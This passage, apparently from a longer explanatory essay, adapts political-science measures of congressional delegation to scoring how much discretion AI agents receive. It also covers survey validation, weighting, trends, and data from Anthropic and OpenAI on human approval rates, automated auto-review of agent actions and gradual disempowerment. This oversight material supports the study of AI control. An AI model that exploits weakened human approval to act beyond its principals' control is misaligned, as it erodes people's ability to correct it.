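More broadly, Bolton and Thrower object that Congress also controls agencies through appropriations, the bills that fund them each year. The committees that write these bills publish reports with detailed instructions. The reports aren't law, but agencies usually follow them because they need money from the same committees the next year.

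In its report on the 1961 appropriation, the Senate committee called for an account of the program's loans every six months. Counting this reporting duty would have lowered the law's score from 1.00 to 0.93, but the coders had no reason to look for it because it was in a separate document from the law.

Bolton and Thrower's measure divides an agency's new budget authority by the number of pages about that agency in the committee report. A typical agency had about $134 million per page between 1980 and 2013. Because Congress funds agencies every year, the measure can show an agency losing discretion, which a sample of landmark laws rarely does.

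In *Where Is Presidential Power?*, Lowande and Shipan (2021) reply that appropriations can't replace the underlying statutes, which themselves grant and restrict authority. They also doubt that the summaries Epstein and O'Halloran used are comparable over time, because the summaries have become shorter while laws have become longer.

An AI agent's principal can exercise the same kind of control through budgets, access and product defaults. Suppose the shop owner doesn't change her 20 provisions but keeps only $50 in the account that pays refunds. The discretion index stays at 0.26, although the account can no longer cover a $90 claim. The company that sells the agent could also add a default setting that holds every refund for an hour so that the owner can cancel it. Her provisions would again be unchanged, and she might not know about the setting.

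It is better to record the budget, the permission scope and the defaults next to the text score than to copy Bolton and Thrower's ratio. The owner's daily cap of $500, divided by the 193 words in her provisions, is about $2.60 per word, and adding a paragraph about the history of her pottery would lower that figure without changing the agent's discretion. With the budget listed separately, readers can see what the score missed when two agents have the same score but very different budgets.

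### Does the score agree with other measures?

Lowande and Shipan wanted to measure the discretion of US presidents, which comes from the Constitution, vague statutes, court rulings and control over appointees. Since no single document covers all of these sources, they asked experts.

The survey covered 54 policy areas. Of the 173 scholars invited, mostly in political science and law, 128 (74%) completed it in 2019. Each scholar saw 20 randomly chosen pairs of policy areas, such as national parks and broadcasting regulation, and picked the area in each pair where they thought presidents have more freedom to change policy without Congress. The scholars were to consider the four most recent presidents, two from each party. The survey produced about 2,560 choices, so each policy area came up about 95 times.

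Choosing between two items is easier than placing one on a scale from 1 to 10, and it doesn't require the experts to agree on what a 7 means. A statistical model then turns the choices into scores. The probability that expert k picks area j over area i is

P = exp[qₖ(dⱼ - dᵢ)] ÷ (1 + exp[qₖ(dⱼ - dᵢ)])

Here dⱼ and dᵢ are the two areas' discretion scores, and qₖ is the expert's quality, meaning how closely they agree with the other experts. If the scores differ by 1, an expert with a q of 1 picks the higher-scoring area 73% of the time, compared with 88% for a q of 2 and 62% for a q of 0.5. The model gives more weight to experts who share the majority's view. This is sensible if the majority is usually right, but it discounts a lone expert who knows better.

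War, military intelligence and trade agreements scored highest, and monetary policy and gun control scored near the bottom. Lowande and Shipan then compared the scores with the number of executive orders presidents had issued in each area since 1992, and found a correlation of 0.29. It rose to 0.32 when they counted only significant orders, and to 0.52 when they used a broader count of presidential actions, partly because that count includes tariff changes and leaves out one unusual category.

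The experts might have been repeating theories they teach. To check, Lowande and Shipan recalculated the scores without the political scientists and found similar results. This makes that explanation less likely, but law professors also follow the news, and if experts judge a president's freedom by how often presidents act, their scores will inevitably show some correlation with executive orders.

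The expert scores were unrelated to two existing measures of agencies' discretion, one based on statutes and the other on appropriations. Lowande and Shipan make a good case that this is because the measures capture different concepts. For example, a rule requiring the President to approve an agency's decision lowers the agency's score on Epstein and O'Halloran's index but adds to the President's power. However, a measure that was pure noise would also be unrelated to the others, so researchers should state in advance which measures they expect to agree with theirs and which they don't.

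### Asking experienced users to compare instructions

A similar survey could test scores for AI agents, though nobody appears to have run one. Researchers might collect 40 sets of refund instructions for the same product and recruit 60 people who have managed such agents. Each person would compare 20 random pairs and say which instructions let the agent make more choices without breaking a rule or exceeding its authority. Each set would come up about 60 times. Researchers could then correlate the resulting ranking separately with the discretion index, the share of decisions left open and the word count.

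The raters should not see any of those scores. Some may assume that the shorter text grants more discretion without reading closely, so the researchers should include a few pairs that grant the same authority at different lengths. If raters consistently pick the shorter text in these pairs, their ranking can't validate a measure based on length. Experienced users may also answer based on how they supervise their own agents, many of which they let run with few approvals, so the question should ask specifically what the instructions allow.

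The survey could also help set the weights. If two sets differ only in that one requires the owner's approval and the other requires a log entry, the raters' choices show how much more restrictive they consider approval. The resulting weight would reflect an average opinion, but it would have better support than one invented by a single coder.

Agreement between two measures is weak evidence that either one measures discretion if they share an input. The index r(1 - k) and the frequency version r(1 - f) both use the count of grants. If a coder wrongly marks ten provisions as grants, both scores rise, and the correlation between them may stay high. The ranking by users is a better check because it doesn't depend on the coder's decisions.

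### Does the score behave as theory predicts?

A valid score should match what theories of delegation predict. According to the *ally principle*, a principal delegates more to an agent that shares its aims, because that agent is less likely to use its freedom against the principal's wishes. Congress should therefore give the executive branch less discretion under divided government, when the President's party does not control both chambers. Congress should also delegate more on complex subjects, where agencies' expertise is more useful.

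Epstein and O'Halloran tested these predictions with regressions, which estimate how discretion varies with one factor while holding the others constant. They measured complexity partly by counting a committee's hearings, assuming that committees hold more hearings when they have more to learn. The table converts some of their estimates into points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change | Estimated effect on discretion |
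|---|---|
| From unified to divided government | 4 points lower |
| The opposition's lead in seats grows by 10 percentage points | About 2 points lower |
| The committee holds 24 more hearings per Congress | About 2 points higher |
| The committee's majority-party members move further from their party as a whole (by one standard deviation) | About 2 points higher |

All of these effects were statistically significant. Divided government is associated with a drop of four points, about a fifth of the average law's score of 18. The estimates use 292 observations, which is more than the number of laws because a law that went to several committees counts more than once. Epstein and O'Halloran removed some outliers that strongly affected the results.

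Bolton and Thrower found a similar effect in entirely different data. They report that agencies had 19% to 28% less discretion when the President's party did not control the chamber whose report was being studied. Their coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so they imply a slightly smaller drop of about 16% to 24%. Two very different measures therefore both fall by roughly a fifth, which is better evidence that each one measures discretion than either result alone.

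### The danger of circular tests

Suppose a researcher finds that a score falls under divided government and concludes that the score is valid. She then uses the same result to show that Congress follows the ally principle. Her argument is circular, because she assumed the principle when she validated the score. If the score had risen instead, she could not have told whether the score or the principle was wrong. Bolton and Thrower acknowledge that the ally principle may fail in some situations.

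One solution is to validate a score with one prediction and use it to test another. Bolton and Thrower did this when they tested the theory that Congress defers to the executive branch on foreign policy. Agencies that deal with foreign affairs did not have significantly more discretion than others. The researchers then tested a narrower version, in which party disagreement matters less for those agencies, and reported strong support for it, although the key estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Earlier scholars had proposed the narrower version, but support for a prediction is weaker evidence when researchers turn to it after their first one fails than when they announce it at the start.

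Researchers should also write down the direction of each prediction. In their numbered list, Epstein and O'Halloran predict that Congress will delegate *less* when a committee's views are far from those of the whole chamber. Their regression shows that it delegates more, and they count this as support. The wording of the list is probably a slip, because the rest of their argument implies that Congress will delegate more, since it would rather trust an agency than an unrepresentative committee. But a reader who had only the list would have to conclude that the prediction failed.

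### Predictions for AI agents

If the same theory holds for people who instruct AI agents, a valid score should be higher when the principal trusts the agent and lower when mistakes would have serious consequences. These predictions have not been tested for AI agents.

Trust here means the owner expects the agent to decide as she would. Researchers could measure it by showing her the agent's decisions on 20 sample claims before she writes any instructions, and counting how many she agrees with. Owners who agree with 19 should leave more decisions open than owners who agree with 12. Researchers should not infer trust from how readily owners approve the agent's requests, because those approvals are part of the agent's actual discretion.

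To test the effect of stakes, researchers could compare shops that sell $15 mugs with shops that sell $3,000 necklaces. The jewelers should leave fewer decisions to the agent. But claims about jewelry may also be harder to judge, and an owner who can't tell a flawed stone from a damaged one has a reason to leave more to the agent. A study that recorded only prices might find no effect because these two influences cancel out, so it should also measure how hard the claims are to judge.

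Researchers can also run experiments on owners, which they can't do with Congress. They could tell a randomly chosen half of a group that the agent decided 99% of past refund claims correctly, and tell the other half 80%. Everyone would then write instructions for the same shop. If the first half's instructions don't score higher, the score may fail to detect a difference in discretion, or owners may respond to trust by supervising less instead of changing their instructions. Researchers could separate these explanations by also letting owners choose how many refunds to review.

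### How a score can fail

The table lists ways in which a discretion score for AI agents could go wrong.

| Failure | How it shows in the data | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The coder's source leaves out grants | Long texts score zero | Recode a sample of the zeros from the full instructions |
| The definition of a grant is too broad | Almost every text counts as delegating, with little variation | Have a second person judge whether each grant affects an outcome that anyone cares about |
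| Control lies outside the text | Agents with equal scores have very different budgets or tools | Record budgets, access and product defaults for each agent |
| The score depends on padding | Scores fall as the number of provisions rises | Add ten trivial rules to a text and score it again |
| The score moves the wrong way | A text scores higher after the agent loses a power | Remove one grant at a time and recalculate |
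| Two measures share the same errors | They correlate closely with each other but not with users' rankings | Compare each with evidence from a different source |
| Raters respond to length | Their rankings follow the word count | Show them texts of different lengths that grant the same authority |
| The test is circular | Researchers count any result as support | Publish the predictions first, and keep one that played no part in building the score |

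## Combining scores from many agents into a trend over time

Researchers who have scored thousands of agents must combine the scores to tell whether agents are getting more discretion from year to year. Their method can determine whether the trend goes up or down.

### The postwar trend in American laws

Epstein and O'Halloran averaged the discretion index of the major laws Congress passed each year from 1947 to 1992. The average was high in the 1960s, the era of the Great Society social programs, and low in the gridlocked 1980s. They note that scholars' worries about delegation changed in the same way. In the late 1960s the political scientist Theodore Lowi feared that delegation would keep expanding, but by the late 1980s others described it as carefully limited.

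When Epstein and O'Halloran split the index into its parts, they found that the delegation ratio had stayed fairly constant while Congress had attached more constraints. They suggest that as government took on more complex work, a fixed number of legislators needed courts, interest groups and other officials to help oversee it.

The index alone could not have shown this. If r stays at 0.28 while k rises from 0.20 to 0.40, d falls from 0.22 to 0.17. It would fall by the same amount if k stayed at 0.20 and r dropped to 0.21, although Congress would then be granting fewer choices. Researchers who track AI agents should therefore publish the averages of r, k and d every year. The average d can't be calculated from the other two if r and k tend to rise together, as they do in the 257 laws.

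The yearly figures are also less reliable than the long-term trend. The sample has fewer than six laws per year, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.16, so a yearly average could easily move by 0.07 even if Congress did not change its habits. One unusual law can move it further. If five laws averaged 0.18 and the sixth was the one-sentence draft amendment, the year's average would be 0.32.

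### What to sample

Researchers could count agent products, deployments (one operator's setup of a product), sessions or single actions. Deployments are the best default because a discretion score describes a text, and each deployment usually has its own text. Sessions and actions can only take the score of their deployment, so sampling them gives busy deployments more weight.

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic sampled tool calls because it can't reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions, and it warns that this method overrepresents work with many steps. If a coding agent makes 500 tool calls per job, a refund agent makes five per claim, and each does one job a day, the coding agent will supply 99% of the sample. For a later report on Claude Code, where sessions are identifiable, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Counting sessions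 is also biased, since someone who opens ten short ones counts ten times as much as someone who keeps one open all day.

The trend also depends on which projects are sampled. Zarzycki found instruction files for agents in 26.3% of popular software projects, but the share was 23.2% in his least popular group and 59.6% among the 89 most popular projects. If a researcher sampled only the most popular projects one year and a broader group the next, adoption would appear to fall sharply. The researcher should also select projects without regard to whether they use agents, because otherwise the sample can't show what share of projects do.

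### How to weight the scores

Suppose a company has three agents. One handles refunds under the shop owner's instructions, one sorts files by an almost fixed rule, and one chooses suppliers and buys stock.

| Agent | Discretion index | Actions per month | Money spent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 0.26 | 1,000 | $15,000 |
| File sorting | 0.05 | 98,000 | $0 |
| Buying stock | 0.60 | 1,000 | $285,000 |

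With equal weights, the average score is 0.30. Weighting by actions lowers it to 0.06, and weighting by money raises it to 0.58. Equal weights are best for studying how people write instructions, because each text counts once. Weighting by actions describes the typical action, which here is moving a file. Weighting by money better reflects what is at stake, but one agent with a huge budget can determine the average, and an agent that screens job applicants but spends nothing gets zero weight. Weighting by the number of people affected would include that agent, though researchers would have to decide whether a rejected applicant counts the same as someone who received a misaddressed email.

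Data on OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows how much weights can matter. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex's output with ChatGPT's, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models produce. Among engineers with business accounts, Codex generated 26.8% of the average engineer's output but 88.3% of the group's total, because the people who use Codex use it heavily. Among people with individual accounts, fewer than 1% had used Codex in the previous four weeks, yet it produced 16.5% of the group's output.

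Agents' scores could also be weighted by hours worked. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six times as many hours as its employees. Hours are a poor weight over long periods, however, because a faster model does the same work in less time and would appear to have less discretion.

The simplest approach is to publish two averages, one with equal weights and one weighted by actions, along with the weights so that others can try different ones.

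### Averages and upper percentiles

An average can stay flat while the most independent agents gain much more freedom. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, while turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These long turns then became somewhat shorter, possibly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and newcomers brought different work. Discretion scores could follow a similar pattern, although turn length is not itself a measure of discretion.

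Upper percentiles need large samples, since only ten of 10,000 deployments lie above the 99.9th percentile. The 95th percentile is more practical because even a sample of 1,000 has 50 deployments above it. Percentiles of the discretion index must also exclude texts below a minimum length, or one-line prompts that score 1 will fill the top of the distribution. The share of listed decisions left open is a better measure for upper percentiles.

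Researchers could instead report how many agents or users pass a fixed threshold. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request for work that would take a person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This is strong evidence that people are delegating bigger tasks, but the share also depends on how often they use the product. If 1% of requests are that large, about 10% of people who send ten requests will send a large one, compared with about 39% of people who send 50. Researchers can avoid this dependence by reporting the share of all requests that pass the threshold.

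### When the mix of agents changes

Suppose some agents do routine work and others do open-ended work, and that researchers weight their scores by the number of actions.

| | Year one: share of actions | Year one: score | Year two: share of actions | Year two: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine agents | 80% | 0.20 | 50% | 0.18 |
| Open-ended agents | 20% | 0.60 | 50% | 0.55 |
| All agents | 100% | 0.28 | 100% | 0.365 |

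Both groups have less discretion in year two, but the average rises from 0.28 to 0.365 because open-ended agents now perform half of the actions. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If the researchers keep the weights from year one, the year-two average is

0.80 × 0.18 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.254

Tighter instructions therefore lowered the average by 0.026, and the change in the mix raised it by 0.111. The rise to 0.365 is real, since a typical action now comes from an agent with more discretion, but owners did not cause it by loosening their instructions. Researchers should publish both averages.

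Fixed weights become outdated as new kinds of agent appear, because an agent that didn't exist in year one has no weight. Economists have the same problem with new products in price indexes, and one solution is to measure each year's change with the previous year's weights and then link the changes together.

The mix of agent users has been changing quickly. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the number of non-developers using Codex through business accounts grew 189-fold between August 2025 and June 2026, faster than the number of developers did. If the two groups write different instructions, the average score across all users will change even if neither group changes how it writes them.

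The June report of the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's regular study of how people use Claude, rated how much Claude could decide for itself on a scale from 1 to 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when they asked for the same kind of output. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The other third came from the different mix of outputs. If Claude Code's share of conversations rose from 10% to 40%, the overall average would rise by about 0.11 points, even if the average for each product stayed the same.

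### What existing data can supply

No existing source can supply a discretion index for society as a whole, but several could supply parts of one. Anthropic's February study covers thousands of customers in many industries. For each of the nearly one million tool calls in the sample, Claude judged whether certain features were present:

| Feature | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent has at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
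| A human appears to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action appears to be irreversible | 0.8% |
| The work is software engineering | Nearly 50% |

The human-involvement figure is probably too high. In Anthropic's hand check of the method, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Any later review by a customer's staff would raise the true figure, but Anthropic can't see it. "Involved" is broad and doesn't mean that someone approved the action. The share of irreversible actions is low, but it amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample.

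Repeating the study would give a useful time series if researchers reported simple and complex work separately. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. If a tenth of all calls moved from the simplest tasks to highly complex ones, the overall share with human involvement would fall by two percentage points, even if people supervised each kind of task as much as before.

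Anthropic's Economic Index may be the closest thing to an existing series. A January report (Anthropic, 2026) introduced the index's autonomy rating using data from November 2025, and the June report provides a later reading. Anthropic says it last updated the index on June 26, 2026. The rating is close to discretion, since translations score low and websites, which involve many choices, score high. But Claude assigns the ratings from conversations, so they reflect how people and the model behave as well as what people authorize.

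Public software projects are the best source of actual instructions to agents. In *AgentTorrent*, Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) found configuration for coding agents in 10,944 of 40,901 active projects, or 26.8%. Their collection, which they plan to update every quarter, includes 25,353 instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and 3,532 settings files, so researchers could score the written rules and the permissions of the same project. The dataset leaves out private projects and agents that do non-software work, and a configuration file doesn't prove that anyone uses the agent.

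Researchers can score past versions of a file from its saved revisions, but only if the file still exists. Zarzycki notes that his histories leave out files that projects had deleted before he collected the data. If projects tend to delete files with loose instructions, the surviving files will make past instructions look stricter than they were. Saving a copy of every file each quarter avoids this.

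A national statistics office could ask a random sample of private businesses how many agents they use, which decisions those agents make without approval, and how much money the agents can spend. The answers could also supply weights for scores from other sources. A survey of one company's customers is a poor substitute for a random sample. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, only 12% of the final sample of about 9,700 people were women, and roughly 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees.

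### Breaks in the series

A series breaks when a change in the product or the method makes earlier and later figures hard to compare. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, except where someone had already set a different default. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with an automated check. On October 22, the company announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps the following week.

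OpenAI's similar feature for Codex shows how large such a break can be. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of them, but automated review did so for only three. The share of actions that reached a person fell from 7.2% to 0.03%, though the ratio depends on the work and the settings.

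If an agent's default setting changes so that an automated checker approves actions instead of the user, the discretion index would miss the change, because a default setting isn't part of the user's instructions. Even if coders included the setting, k, the number of constraint types, would stay the same, since approval by the user and approval by an automated checker each count as one type. A series therefore needs a separate figure for the share of actions that a person approves.

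Other indicators can still be measured, but their meaning changes. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code users had written allow-rules in June, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so the same share would represent less freedom from human and automated checks after August than before.

Enterprise customers initially had to opt in, so the staggered launch offers a way to estimate the effect of the new default. Suppose the share of actions that people approve fell from 70% to 20% on the plans that switched, and from 72% to 66% among enterprise customers. Subtracting the second fall from the first suggests that the default accounts for 44 of the 50 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The comparison also works only briefly, because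 Anthropic planned to switch enterprise customers within about a month.

Researchers should mark a change like this on the chart and leave it in the series, because users really did stop approving most actions. They should remove breaks that come from their own methods. The March version of AgentTorrent contained 15,591 configuration items, and the November version has 62,374. The fourfold increase doesn't measure growth in use, because Baltes and colleagues had added another coding agent, two more kinds of configuration and new selection methods, and they warn that such changes can alter the totals even if adoption stays the same. Applying the new rules to the old sample would show how much of the increase came from the method. Researchers should take the same precaution when they switch to a new coding model.

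Seasonal events can look like trends if the sampling dates change. The Economic Index used to sample seven days at a time and now samples continuously. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May, so a seven-day sample from mid-April would have greatly overstated how common they usually are.

Tracking a single file name can also be misleading, because the number of new CLAUDE.md files could fall even as more projects gave agents instructions. Between January and August 2025, 73.7% of the projects that began writing instructions for agents started with CLAUDE.md, but since May 2026 only 17.1% have. Most now start with AGENTS.md, which Claude Code itself began to read in September.

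### Why a sum of scores does not measure human influence

The sum of all the agents' scores can rise even when people haven't handed over any more power. If the shop owner replaced her refund agent with three copies that shared the same claims and daily cap, the total would rise from 0.26 to 0.78, although the agents would make no more decisions than before. The total also leaves out the decisions that people still make, so it can't show what share of decisions is made by agents or by people.

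A sum of scores also doesn't show how many independent decision-makers there are. If 500 shops each have a refund agent that scores 0.26, the total is 130 whether the agents run on 500 different models or on one. If they share a model that is too strict about late returns, customers can't escape the mistake by going to another shop. Even if the errors of any two agents have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard formula for correlated errors implies that 500 agents average out their mistakes only about as well as ten independent agents would. A society-wide series should therefore record which model each agent uses and what share of decisions depends on the most common one.

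The total also gives equal weight to discretion that people can take back and discretion they can't. A Claude Code user can return to manual approval by pressing two keys, and a company's administrator can turn auto mode off for everyone. But people need time and knowledge to judge when to do so. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many employees instead build tools to monitor the agents' work. Discretion that people are entitled to take back may therefore be hard to recover in practice, a concern raised in the argument about gradual disempowerment.

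Researchers could measure how hard it is to take discretion back from agents by asking a random sample of businesses to do without an agent for a day. They would record how long people took to take over, how many decisions they completed and how many were correct. If the businesses repeated the exercise each year and did worse while their agents' scores stayed the same, the discretion would have become harder to take back even though the instructions had not changed.
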